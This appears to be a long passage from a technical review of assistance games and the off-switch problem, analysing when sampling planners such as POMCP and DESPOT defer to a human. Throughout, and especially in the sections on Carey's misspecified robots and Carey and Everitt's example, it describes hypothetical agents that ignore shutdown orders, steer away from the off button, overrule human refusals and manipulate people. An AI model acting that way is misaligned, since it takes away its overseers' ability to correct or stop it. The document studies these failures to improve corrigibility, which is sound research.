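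They prove that in any game where both players share the same payoff, a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a person who doesn't teach. Three comparisons establish this. A literal robot is the best partner for a non-teaching person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't help. A person who starts to teach the literal robot does so because it improves the result, or at least doesn't worsen it. And the pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teaching person. The four pairings therefore rank, from best to worst:

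1. pragmatic robot, teaching person
2. literal robot, teaching person
3. literal robot, non-teaching person
4. pragmatic robot, non-teaching person.

Milli and Dragan then tested this with data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through grids where each of three tile colors could be safe or dangerous. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would study their route, and they also earned the learner's points. The robots had to infer which colors were safe.

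As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that a teaching model was the better description of only 70% of the would-be teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, too little to explain its poor results with real people. They conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

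In Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen, robots that expected people to teach them got the right meal more than 90% of the time when people did. When people didn't teach, the robots succeeded about 70% of the time if the people were rational and 40% if they were noisy. A small pilot study suggested that real people do teach when they work with a robot, but Malik and colleagues describe it as very preliminary.

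The table gives the chance that a wrong assumption makes the robot build the wrong shape in the block task, when the prior for A is 20%, that prior is accurate, and people are rational. The literal robot fails whenever the person wants A, and the pragmatic robot fails when the person wants B, isn't teaching, and happens to start at the side.

| | Person who teaches | Person who acts as if alone |
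|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 20% | 20% |
| Pragmatic robot | 0% | 40% |

If 70% of people teach, the pragmatic robot fails 12% of the time and is the better choice. But if the prior for A is 1% and accurate, the literal robot fails 1% of the time and the pragmatic robot about 15%, because the pragmatic robot lets one ambiguous move outweigh that prior.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result, even if its model of the person is inaccurate. Pragmatic reasoning also counteracts the overconfidence of literal robots. The reply proposes judging robots by whether a person who knows how the robot works can get what they want, though it doesn't dispute that pragmatic robots may make more mistakes. By that standard the pragmatic robot is better in the block task, because someone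 who wants B can always get it by starting on top, while someone who wants A can't get it at all from a confident literal robot. How much this control is worth depends on how far designers trust the robot's prior, and the published evidence doesn't show whether ordinary users would learn to use it.

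## How many samples does deference take?

A sampling planner can bypass the human through bad luck, even if its posterior and its human model are both correct. The number of samples needed to make this unlikely depends on how much better waiting is than acting and on how the planner uses its samples. In the second hotel example, asking Alice is worth 0.5 more than booking. To choose wrongly only 1% of the time, Rob needs about 35,000 simulations of each option if he simulates them separately, but 44 if he tries both options on the same draws.

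The figures for Rob are calculations from the hotel examples, not experimental results. They assume a simulator with a fixed and accurate model of Alice.

### What near-optimal planning guarantees

Guarantees for approximate planners often say that the planner's choices are worth, on average, within some small amount ε of the best possible. In the off-switch game, such a guarantee also limits how often the planner fails to wait. Suppose waiting is the best move, with margin Δ. Each time the planner does something else, it gives up at least Δ. If it does so with probability *p*, it loses at least *p* · Δ on average. That loss can't exceed ε, so

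*p* ≤ ε/Δ.

A planner with ε = 0.1 fails to ask at most 1.25% of the time in the first hotel example, where Δ is 8, and at most 20% of the time in the second, where Δ is 0.5. If Rob's belief runs from −1 to 99, Δ is 0.005 and the formula gives 20, which sets no limit because a probability can't exceed 1. In that case, a Rob who never asked would still collect 49 of a possible 49.005.

A high score therefore provides little evidence of deference. Even in the second example, a planner that always books gets 98.8% of the best possible value.

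The guarantee also weakens as the agent learns, because the margin shrinks as the agent's uncertainty does. If the planner's ε is fixed, the margin eventually falls below it, and from then on the bound doesn't rule out the agent bypassing the human every time.

### Simulating each option separately

POMCP, the tree search described earlier, draws a new reward parameter for each simulation and tries one move on it. Its averages for booking and for asking therefore come from different draws. One simulated booking in the second hotel example returns anything from −10 to 90, with a standard deviation of 28.9. One simulated question returns anything from 0 to 90, with a standard deviation of 28.1. After N simulations of each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

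√(28.9² + 28.1²) / √N ≈ 40.3/√N.

Rob is trying to detect a true difference of 0.5. With 100 simulations of each option, the standard error is 4, and booking looks better 45% of the time. That rate falls to 35% with 1,000 simulations, 11% with 10,000, and 1% with about 35,000. The planner for adaptive humans needed a similar number of visits to overcome its early bias against asking, but that is a coincidence, because the simulated Alice here never makes a mistake.

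The first hotel example is much easier. The margin is 8 and the standard error is about 35/√N, so 100 simulations of each option reduce the error rate to about 1%.

These numbers are within the range that researchers use. Malik and colleagues gave their planners 30,000 samples in most of their kitchen tests and up to 500,000 in one. If Rob split 30,000 simulations evenly between booking and asking, he would wrongly book about 6% of the time, and with 500,000 he almost never would.

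Deference takes many simulations mainly when the margin is small. Halving the margin quadruples the number needed, while cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only raises it from 35,000 to about 147,000. A designer may well want the lower rate, since a planner that errs 1% of the time has a 63% chance of erring at least once in 100 independent decisions.

Learning narrows the posterior, which makes the simulated returns less noisy, but it shrinks the margin between the options much faster, so the agent needs more simulations. For the earlier example of a rational human and a normal belief with mean 1, keeping the error rate at 1% takes about 1,400 simulations of each option when the standard deviation is 1, about 150,000 when it is 0.5, and about 210 billion when it is 0.25. Fifteen observations of the human were enough to reduce the agent's standard deviation from 1 to 0.25.

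When the margin is small, Rob loses little by choosing wrongly, by definition. With 100 simulations of each option, he errs 45% of the time and loses 0.5 each time, or 0.23 per decision on average. Alice would barely notice this loss if his posterior is correct, but people want an off switch mainly in case it is wrong. Rob can also lose much more when disasters are rare, because the margin can be large and the planner can still miss it.

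### Trying both options on the same draws

Suppose Rob instead draws N values of U and computes the return from booking and from asking for each one. As in the deference theorem, asking a reliable Alice is at least as good as booking for every value of U, so asking's average return over the same draws is at least as high.

The large swings in U, which caused nearly all the earlier noise, now affect both averages equally and cancel. The only remaining source of error is a tie, which happens when every draw is positive. In the second hotel example, the probability of a tie is 0.9^N, which drops below 1% at N = 44.

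| Rob's belief about U | Margin Δ | Separate draws per option for a 1% error rate | Shared draws for a 1% chance of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −40 to 60 | 8 | about 100 | 10 |
| Uniform, −10 to 90 | 0.5 | about 35,000 | 44 |
| Uniform, −1 to 99 | 0.005 | about 360 million | 459 |

The number of samples needed with separate draws depends on the size of the margin. If the draws are shared and the human is reliable, it depends only on the probability that the action is harmful, which falls more slowly than the margin as the standard deviation shrinks. For the normal belief, shared draws need 27 samples when the standard deviation is 1, about 200 when it is 0.5 and about 145,000 when it is 0.25. That last figure is still large, but separate draws would need 210 billion, more than a million times as many.

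Many implementations break a tie by returning whichever option comes first in a list, so the order in which a programmer typed the moves could decide whether Rob asks. Breaking ties in favor of asking would make him ask every time in this example.

That rule stops working if asking carries any penalty, because a tie then becomes a small advantage for booking. Shared draws still help, but Rob has to estimate how much Alice's refusals save him instead of just finding one bad draw. With a penalty of 0.1, he needs roughly 100 shared draws for a 1% error rate. With a penalty of 0.4, which leaves a true margin of 0.1, he needs about 1,700.

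Mistakes by Alice have a larger effect. If she gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, asking still beats booking by 0.09. But wrongly refusing a booking loses 45 on average, while correctly refusing one saves only 5, so one simulated mistake can offset about nine correct refusals. With 100 shared draws, asking looks worse than booking more than a third of the time. Reducing this to 1% takes about 18,000 shared draws, compared with about 1.1 million separate draws. The claim that asking can never look worse holds only if the human is always right.

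### A planner that shares its samples

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that works this way. It first draws K *scenarios*, each consisting of a starting state, which here includes the reward parameter, and a list of random numbers that determines every later chance event. Within a scenario, any sequence of actions has exactly one outcome. The planner then builds a single tree and scores every plan in it on the same K scenarios.

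Most of the tests used K = 500 scenarios. The large Pac-Man problem used 100, to keep planning within one second per move. With 500 scenarios, the chance of a tie in the second hotel example is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. If Rob's belief runs from −1 to 99 instead, the chance is 0.7%.

Besides sharing scenarios, DESPOT has to find one plan that does well across all the scenarios that look alike to the agent. An older method, hindsight optimization, also draws K scenarios, but it plans for each one separately and averages the results. Ye and colleagues point out that this gives only an upper bound on the value of acting under uncertainty. It repeats QMDP's error of assuming that the agent will soon know everything.

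Tree search can also share random draws, a technique known as *common random numbers*. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) mentions earlier work that added it to reduce noise. Standard POMCP doesn't use this technique.

Ye and colleagues prove that, with high probability, DESPOT's plan is nearly as good as any small plan. This kind of guarantee can be stronger than a limit on the average loss. If the plan is within ε of the best one with 99% probability, and ε is less than Δ, the planner fails to wait at most 1% of the time. But the theorem covers every problem of a given size, so its bound is very conservative. In the second hotel example, it requires about seven million scenarios to guarantee a loss of less than 0.5 with 99% probability, compared with 44 from the direct calculation.

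A designer therefore can't use the theorem to work out how many scenarios a particular decision needs. Calculating the number directly works for the hotel example only because that example is simple enough to solve by hand.

Discounting can also keep DESPOT from asking, regardless of sampling. Planners like this usually discount later rewards, and Ye and colleagues describe a factor of 0.95 per step as typical. If asking Alice delays the booking by one step, the value of asking falls from 40.5 to about 38.5, and even an exact planner would book at once.

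### Disasters too rare to sample

Suppose booking a hotel is worth 40 to Alice, unless she has a severe allergy to something in the rooms, in which case it is worth −80,000. The chance that she has the allergy is one in a thousand. Alice knows whether she has it, but Rob doesn't. On average, booking is worth 39.96 − 80 = −40.04 and asking is worth 39.96. The best alternative to asking is switching off, which is worth 0, so the margin is 39.96, five times as large as in the first hotel example.

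A thousand simulated bookings will miss the allergy entirely with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Booking then looks as if it is worth exactly 40.

If Rob simulates asking separately from booking, the simulated Alice refuses whenever the allergy appears, so the return is 0 instead of 40 and the average for asking falls slightly below 40. Rob therefore books when the allergy appears in the simulations of asking but not in those of booking, which happens 23% of the time. In another 14% of cases it appears in neither, and the two options tie. If both options use the same draws, Rob never rates booking above asking, but the options tie 37% of the time.

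Booking by mistake lowers the reward by 80 on average, so a 23% error rate loses about 18.6 per decision, nearly half the value of asking. To miss an event of probability *p* no more than 1% of the time, a planner needs about 4.6/*p* draws. That is about 4,600 draws for this allergy and 4.6 million for a one-in-a-million disaster.

*Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2020) tests this problem on a version of the tiger puzzle. The tiger is behind the right-hand door only 1% of the time, but opening that door when it is there gives a reward of −10,000. Opening a door without the tiger gives a reward of 10. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reports the correct location 85% of the time. POMCP averaged −5.6 and DESPOT −2.2, although the agent could do much better by listening more. A version of DESPOT that deliberately oversampled the dangerous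 case, and corrected for this when averaging, scored about 3.7. It was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, a level that ordinary DESPOT didn't reach with 500.

Five hundred scenarios were too few because the agent plans again after each observation, and an observation can make the dangerous case rarer. The chance that 500 scenarios all miss a 1% event is only 0.7%. But if the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, the probability that the tiger is on the right falls from 1% to 0.18%, and a fresh set of 500 scenarios misses that case 41% of the time. The right-hand door then looks completely safe, but opening it is worth about −7.8 on average, so the agent should listen again.

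The same thing can happen to an agent that learns from people. Each reassuring observation makes the remaining danger seem less likely, so the planner samples it less often, and the agent may stop asking before the danger is small enough to ignore. Luo and colleagues' agent listens for a tiger instead of consulting a person, but its choice between acting and gathering more evidence resembles Rob's.

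Rare disasters pose an additional problem for tree search. UCB1, the rule that decides which move to simulate next, contains a constant that should grow with the range of possible returns. Kim and colleagues tested UCB1 on a choice between two options. One usually led to a loss of about 30 and the other to a loss of about 70, and each had a 10% chance of a loss of 1,000. With a constant of 50, UCB1 picked the better option only about 60% of the time, little better than guessing. A constant of 400 worked better there but badly when there were no disasters, because UCB1 then simulated the worse option too often.

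Silver and Veness set the constant to the range of returns, which is about 80,000 in the allergy example. With a constant that large, the search would divide its simulations almost equally among all the moves for a very long time, but it would at least keep sampling bookings until the allergy appeared. With a constant of 40, it could settle on a few moves without ever sampling the outcome that makes one of them dangerous.

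### Ten hotels and one question

Suppose Rob now has ten hotels to consider instead of one. Each has a value drawn independently from −10 to 90, and he can either book one of them or ask Alice about the first. Booking any of them has an expected value of 40 and asking has an expected value of 40.5, so the margin is still 0.5.

After 100 simulations of each option, the estimate for each hotel has a standard error of about 2.9. Rob compares asking with whichever hotel looks best, and the highest of ten such estimates is on average about 1.54 standard errors too high. The best-looking hotel therefore appears to be worth about 44.4, an overestimate of 4.4, which is almost nine times the margin. Rob now asks only about 11% of the time, compared with 55% when there was one hotel.

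Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even when each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high on average, because people tend to pick options whose errors make them look better. If three options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations. For thirty options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a figure of about two.

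The overestimate is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the decision-maker finds the best option 92% of the time and overestimates it by 0.21 standard deviations. When they are 0.2 apart, the success rate falls to 42% and the overestimate rises to 0.84. Rob's margin after 100 simulations is about 0.17 standard deviations.

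More simulations eventually solve the problem. With ten hotels, Rob needs nearly 60,000 simulations of each option for a 1% error rate, compared with 35,000 for one hotel. The total rises more steeply, from 70,000 to over 600,000, because Rob has to simulate eleven options instead of two.

Sharing draws doesn't remove the inflation. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) analyzes scoring several options on the same series of observations and picking the best. The expected inflation is never negative, even if all the options are worth the same. For Rob, each draw could specify what Alice thinks of all ten hotels, but a run of draws that happened to favor the seventh hotel would still make it look better than asking about the first.

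It helps to give Rob a separate question for each hotel. If he simulates every option separately, the estimated value of the best-looking question is inflated by about as much as that of the best-looking booking, and he is back to choosing wrongly a little under half the time. If he uses the same draws for every option, asking about a hotel can never look worse than booking it. A planner is much more likely to bypass the human when it has a single general option to consult them and a long list of specific actions.

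### When selection favors asking

The optimizer's curse can also make Rob overestimate the value of asking Alice. If he hears her answer and then decides for himself, his plan includes a later choice for each possible reply, and sampling errors can inflate his estimates of what those choices are worth.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains this for decision trees in general. If someone estimates the value of each option, picks the best-looking one at every decision point and then averages the estimates for the chosen options, the result overstates the value of the whole tree. The choices may be sensible given the evidence, but the estimated value of having them is too high.

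Suppose a hotel's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −50 to 50, so booking it is worth 0 on average. Rob can ask an open question with 100 equally likely replies, none of which is informative about the hotel's value. With 500 shared scenarios, about five fall under each reply. Rob plans to book after every reply whose scenarios happen to have a positive average. On those samples, the question appears to be worth about 5, although it is worth nothing.

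Ye and colleagues found a similar error in an experiment. An adventurer can drive toward a treasure or stay put, and a noisy sensor reports the treasure's value at every step. Each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, so the best plan is to stay. When the sensor had two possible readings, all 1,000 trees they built, each from 500 scenarios, recommended staying. With 50 possible readings, about half of the trees recommended driving on. Only about five scenarios remained for each reading after the first step, so the planner easily underestimated the risk of damage.

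The proposed solution subtracts a penalty, λ, for every decision point in a plan, so a complicated plan is chosen only if it looks clearly better than a simple one. With the penalty, the adventurer always stayed put.

The same penalty can discourage consulting the human. Booking at once takes one decision. If Rob has to act on Alice's answer himself, asking takes two when she says yes, one to ask and one to book. When she says no, he does nothing, which is the default and adds no penalty. In the second hotel example, any λ above 0.5 would outweigh the true benefit of asking, and Rob would book however many scenarios he used. In Ye and colleagues' main tests, the best values of λ were between 0 and 0.1. With a λ of 0.1, Rob would still ask in that example, but not if his belief ran from −1 to 99, where asking gains only 0.005. They chose λ by how much reward the planner earned in training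 runs, and whether Rob asks would barely affect that reward.

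## What happens when the posterior itself is approximate or wrong?

If a planner's posterior is wrong, more simulations don't help, because every simulation starts from a reward parameter drawn from that posterior. A longer search only estimates the wrong margin more precisely. The agent may then bypass a human it should have consulted and may dismiss the human's objections as mistakes.

### Losing a possibility

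POMCP represents its posterior as a set of guesses, called particles, and a small set can miss an unlikely possibility. A set of 200 particles has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of missing a possibility that has a 1% probability.

In a milder version of the allergy example, booking the hotel is worth 40 to Alice if she has no allergy and −1,000 if she does. The chance of an allergy is 1%, and Alice gives the wrong answer 1% of the time.

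| Rob's belief | Book at once | Ask Alice | Margin for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 29.6 | 39.1 | +9.5 |
| 200 particles, none with the allergy | 40 | 39.6 | −0.4 |

In the second row, Rob books without asking, and he would do the same even after a million simulations. This differs from the missed disasters described earlier, where the posterior was correct and a new set of draws might have included the allergy.

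The missing particle also changes how Rob interprets a refusal. With the exact posterior, one "no" raises the probability of an allergy from 1% to 50%, and a second independent "no" raises it to 99%. Without the particle, the probability stays at zero. POMCP keeps only the particles that match Alice's reply, and in all of those she is healthy and said "no" by mistake. Rob still values the booking at 40 after any number of refusals. If his human model says that Alice never makes mistakes, no particle matches, and the update as Silver and Veness describe it would run forever.

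A possibility that starts with some particles can also lose them. Each update draws at random from the old collection, so the number of particles for each θ drifts even when the observation has nothing to do with θ. A possibility with two particles out of 200 will probably disappear within five such updates. If the collection starts evenly split between two recipes, it takes about 280 uninformative updates, on average, for all 200 particles to represent the same recipe. These figures are calculated from the sampling rule. In many planning problems, the hidden state keeps changing, which creates new particles, but a reward parameter stays fixed, so these updates don't restore lost possibilities.

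A larger collection of particles delays the loss. Silver and Veness also suggest adding new particles, for example by applying random noise to existing ones. This works well for a robot's position, where a slightly wrong particle is still close to the truth. Noise might change a hotel's value from 40 to 43, but it won't introduce the possibility of an allergy. A programmer would have to think of allergies and add particles for them.

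### Too confident or not confident enough

An approximate posterior can include every possibility and still be too narrow. If the human is rational, narrowing the agent's belief around the same mean never increases the expected advantage of waiting for the human, because the human has less to correct. A posterior that is too wide makes waiting look better than it is.

In the earlier example of a normal belief with mean 1 and a noisily rational human (β = 0.25), the margin is positive when the standard deviation is above about 0.7 and negative when it is below. If the correct standard deviation is 1 but the agent's approximation gives 0.5, the agent bypasses the human and loses 0.059 per decision. If the correct value is 0.5 but the approximation gives 1, the agent waits when it should act and loses 0.021. Overconfidence is therefore the worse error in this example, even when only reward is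 counted.

The rule about narrowing has a small exception when the human is noisy. Shrinking the standard deviation from 0.25 to zero raises the margin from −0.022 to −0.018, but the agent bypasses the human in both cases.

Overconfidence often comes from counting the same evidence more than once. If Alice repeats one opinion about the hotel three times and Rob treats it as three separate observations, his standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5 instead of 0.71. With a rational Alice and an estimated value of 1, that mistake cuts his margin from 0.025 to 0.004.

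Designers could deliberately choose approximations that are too wide, but in the off-switch paper's simulation of a designer, extra uncertainty also made the robot less useful.

### Doubting one's own updating

Neth argues that approximation is unavoidable. He cites Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact Bayesian updating is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems, including the traveling salesperson problem, that no known method solves quickly in every case. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the exact answer is NP-hard too. Both are worst-case results, so they don't imply that any particular robot's posterior is poor, but they do rule out a general guarantee that it will be good (unless NP problems turn out to be easy).

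Good's theorem doesn't cover an agent that knows this about itself. Neth (2023) argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that such an agent can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information.

The second hotel example shows why. Suppose Rob hears Alice's answer and then decides for himself, but with probability δ he gets it backwards, doing nothing after a "yes" and booking after a "no". Hearing her answer is then worth 40.5 − 41δ. If δ is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without hearing her answer. The same formula applies when Alice gives misleading answers, because the outcome is the same whichever of them makes the error.

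In the off-switch game, however, the human's decision takes effect automatically, without Rob having to process the answer. Waiting is therefore worth 40.5 no matter how badly he would have updated. Neth acknowledges in a footnote that if the decision is automatic, the threat to deference comes from misleading signals, and that the argument about updating applies only when the agent itself acts on the answer.

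In the automatic version, self-doubt can even strengthen the case for waiting. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 5% chance that he formed his belief wrongly and that the hotel's value lies between −40 and 60 instead of −10 and 90. His margin then rises from 0.5 to 0.875, and the error rate he tolerates from Alice rises from 1.2% to 2.2%. *The Veto Variable* makes a related distinction by limiting its argument that an agent has a reason to weaken human control to agents that see no corrective value in being overruled, either as evidence about the goal or as a way to catch their own errors.

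Neth's argument is therefore weak against the original game but stronger against real systems. A software agent usually has to read a stop message, work out what it refers to and stop itself. An agent that expects to do this badly has a reason to avoid getting the message.

### A sign error in the reward

So far, Rob has at least started with the right set of possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2017) examines agents whose model is *misspecified*, meaning it doesn't include the truth.

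In Carey's basic game, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and tells the robot which action to take. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

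The faulty robot always takes the risky action, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. It does this even if it learns θ perfectly from the human's orders, because it is wrong about what θ implies. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. These losses lower the average reward by 2.5, and the reward never exceeds 2 in any game, so the human's expected reward is negative under every strategy and at best −1.05.

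Carey then adds an off switch in several ways. Being off is worth 0 to the human.

| Version of the game | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Can the human expect a positive reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| Shutdown is hard-coded | Shuts down | Yes |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the place where the button works | Avoids it | No |
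| As above, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | No, exactly 0 |
| As above, but shutting down pays what carrying on would have, and avoiding the button costs 0.01 | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same, but avoiding the button earns 0.01 | Avoids the button | No |

The switch makes no difference when the robot decides for itself. The faulty robot values shutting down at 0 and carrying on at 2 or 54, so it is certain that carrying on is better, and a shutdown order gives it no useful information.

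Hard-coding removes the decision from the robot. The human can order the safe action and then press the button if the robot takes the risky path anyway. This strategy earns 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. A human who orders the risky action when θ is 0, and presses the button only when θ is 1, would average 1.45 by the same arithmetic.

But hard-coding controls only what the robot does once someone gives the order. In the third version, the faulty robot takes a route on which nobody can give it. The robot doesn't expect the human to want it off, but people in Carey's model choose at random in up to 1% of cases, and even that small chance of a mistaken press is enough to make it avoid the button when the detour loses no points. In the last two versions, which use a simple form of utility indifference, the outcome depends on whether the detour loses or gains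 one hundredth of a point.

The negative totals depend on the numbers Carey chose. If the worst outcome were −20 instead of −50, the human could expect +0.45 without any off switch. But the faulty robot would still ignore orders, so its failure to defer doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

This failure depends on the robot having no doubt about the sign. Suppose the faulty robot gave a 1% chance to the minus sign, and so a 0.5% chance to the case in which the risky action costs 50. Shutdown orders are about 300 times as likely in that case as in the others, where people give them only by accident. One order would raise the probability of that case from 0.5% to about 60%, and the robot would shut down. A little doubt of the right kind is therefore enough, provided the robot's stored belief includes it. If the robot stored its belief as 200 particles, there would be a 37% chance that none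 of them represented a 0.5% possibility.

Carey concludes more generally from this that the deference theorem protects people only if the agent is uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. Designers will need approximations, which would have to be free of bugs and let the agent learn the important parameters in every future situation where its values might turn out to be wrong. An off switch exists for cases where some other safeguard has failed, so it shouldn't depend on all these conditions being met.

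The paper instead recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The agent should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its reward function or prior is wrong. Carey thinks an assistance game could include such a module but doesn't construct one. More recent proposals also rely less on the posterior. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to satisfy human preferences, and offers a method for making any goal corrigible. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies when to use limited human oversight, without requiring the agent to be uncertain about preferences.

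### Leaving out something people care about

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulates what happens when a robot's model of the reward leaves something out, which is a more ordinary mistake than a sign error. In each round, a human orders an action, and the robot hears the order before choosing whether to follow it. The simulation therefore measures obedience but doesn't test whether the robot would wait for an order. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as a hotel's price and location, and the weights are the reward parameter.

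They prove that a robot with a correct posterior does at least as well, on average, as one that always obeys. As in Good's theorem, this is because the robot can always choose to follow every order. They also prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. The best possible robot acts on its average estimate of the weights. Planning on the average reward removed Rob's reason to ask earlier, but it does no harm here because the order has already arrived and one round doesn't affect the next.

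The simulations used ten actions, ten features and a noisy human. The robot acted on a maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that would make the orders so far most probable. It started out obedient and became less so as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. When the human was less rational, the robot took longer to learn what the human wanted but eventually gained more by disobeying.

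Milli and colleagues then tested robots whose reward models had the wrong features. A robot missing some features was less obedient than it should have been, and in some cases people would have been better off with one that simply followed orders. A robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct model, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

The hotel example suggests why. Suppose Alice refuses rooms with feather pillows, but Rob's model includes only price and location. He can't represent the pattern in her refusals, so he treats them as noise and learns to overrule them. If his model included pillows, carpets and a dozen other details, he could find a sensible explanation for almost any refusal, and would follow more of them. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

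### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to notice that its model is incomplete. They prove that a robot using maximum likelihood will follow the first order it hears if some set of weights would make that order the best choice. If no set of weights would, that is a sign that the model is missing something.

The robot begins with a trial period in which it always obeys. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. If its choice nearly always matches the order, the robot starts using its own judgment after the trial. Otherwise it keeps obeying for good. In simulations with a ten-round trial, this robot did better than one without this check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

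The test catches large gaps more easily than small ones. If the robot sees only one feature, the only actions that can ever be best are the two with the highest and lowest values of that feature, so many orders will look inexplicable. But if it sees nine of the ten features and has ten actions to choose from, every action is best under some set of weights, barring exact coincidences, so the robot would always pass. This follows from a geometric argument that isn't in the paper. A short trial can also miss rare situations. One that arises in one round out of a hundred has a 90% chance of not coming up in ten rounds.

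Carey criticizes the test for relying on the robot's own model. Suppose people always choose a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software treats the two as the same action and always performs the bad version. As far as the robot can tell, it predicts every order perfectly during the trial, so it passes and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders while its records showed full agreement with the human. The test can't detect that the robot's categories are wrong, though it can detect preferences that those categories fail to explain.

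### Getting the human wrong

The robot can also be wrong about how people make choices. Milli and colleagues found that a robot using maximum likelihood, a cruder method than full Bayesian inference, acts correctly even if it misjudges how noisy people are. If it assumes twice the correct amount of noise, it doubles every estimated weight, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The fully Bayesian robot lacks this protection because its noise assumption determines how far it trusts orders over its prior.

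This doesn't carry over to the off-switch game. A maximum likelihood estimate is a single set of weights with no uncertainty around it, so a robot that relies on one would never gain by asking a human who makes mistakes, even though it might obey the first order it heard.

Other mistakes about people can do more harm. Carey and Everitt give an example in which a person wants one of three things, and the agent can manipulate the person before hearing what they want. Under one model of the person, manipulation shifts the answer predictably, so the agent can undo the shift; under another, the answer stays accurate. Whichever model the agent thinks more likely, its best plan is to manipulate the person and use that model to interpret the answer, which it expects to be worth more than 2/3. If it has picked the wrong model, it misreads every answer and gets −2/3, which is worse than being off.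 An agent that does what the person asks without manipulating them gets 2/3 under both models.

Designers might try to preserve deference by telling the agent that people never make mistakes. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave point out that the agent would then learn false things from the mistakes people do make. If Alice once approves a harmful booking by accident, Rob rules out the possibility that it harms her. No later objection can bring that possibility back, just as if Rob had lost the particle for it.

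A commenter on their post argues that misspecification is a more serious problem than irrationality, because people's irrationality need not cause much trouble if the agent knows exactly how they are irrational and its prior includes their real values. A co-author of the post replies that the problem is indeed severe and doubts that any model of people could be accurate enough to remove it. The co-author prefers methods that tolerate a wrong model, perhaps by using several human models or by abandoning Bayesian updating.

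The commenter also objects that people in an assistance game can correct what the agent believes about their goals, but not how it forms those beliefs. Giving the agent several human models would let people correct more, but only within the range of models its designers included.

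## What have experiments with these planners shown?

In experiments, planners that are unsure of their reward can save people work, learn from corrections and ask questions at good times. But no published experiment appears to have measured how often a sampling planner of this kind bypasses a human who has an off switch, so the existing results are only indirect evidence about deference.

### Helping people build houses

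AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues built, is the largest test of planning under reward uncertainty. Its task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A person and the assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the person sees the blueprint, and the two can watch each other but can't talk. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each mistake.

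The first experiments used PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error without planning ahead. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. An assistant that does almost nothing rarely overrides anyone, but only because it has failed to learn the task. A test of deference would have to distinguish this inactivity from waiting for a human's answer.

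AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from choosing an action. A neural network takes in the history of the game and predicts four things:

- which type of block belongs at each location, which serves as the posterior over the reward parameter
- what the person will do next
- how much reward is still to come
- which action the tree search will favor.

The search picks an action for the assistant, samples a human action from the network's prediction, and estimates the reward by averaging over the network's predictions of the house. It then feeds the new history back into the network and repeats. When it reaches a history that isn't yet in the tree, it uses the network's prediction of future reward instead of a random rollout. Instead of averaging, POMCP samples one reward parameter and keeps it for the whole simulation.

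Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on 1,000 episodes with houses that weren't used in training. They used a model that imitates human builders in place of a person.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | Actions by simulated person | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
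| AssistanceZero, no search during the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and saved the simulated person 42 actions. A version of its network without memory contributed nothing, presumably because it couldn't accumulate evidence about the house from one step to the next.

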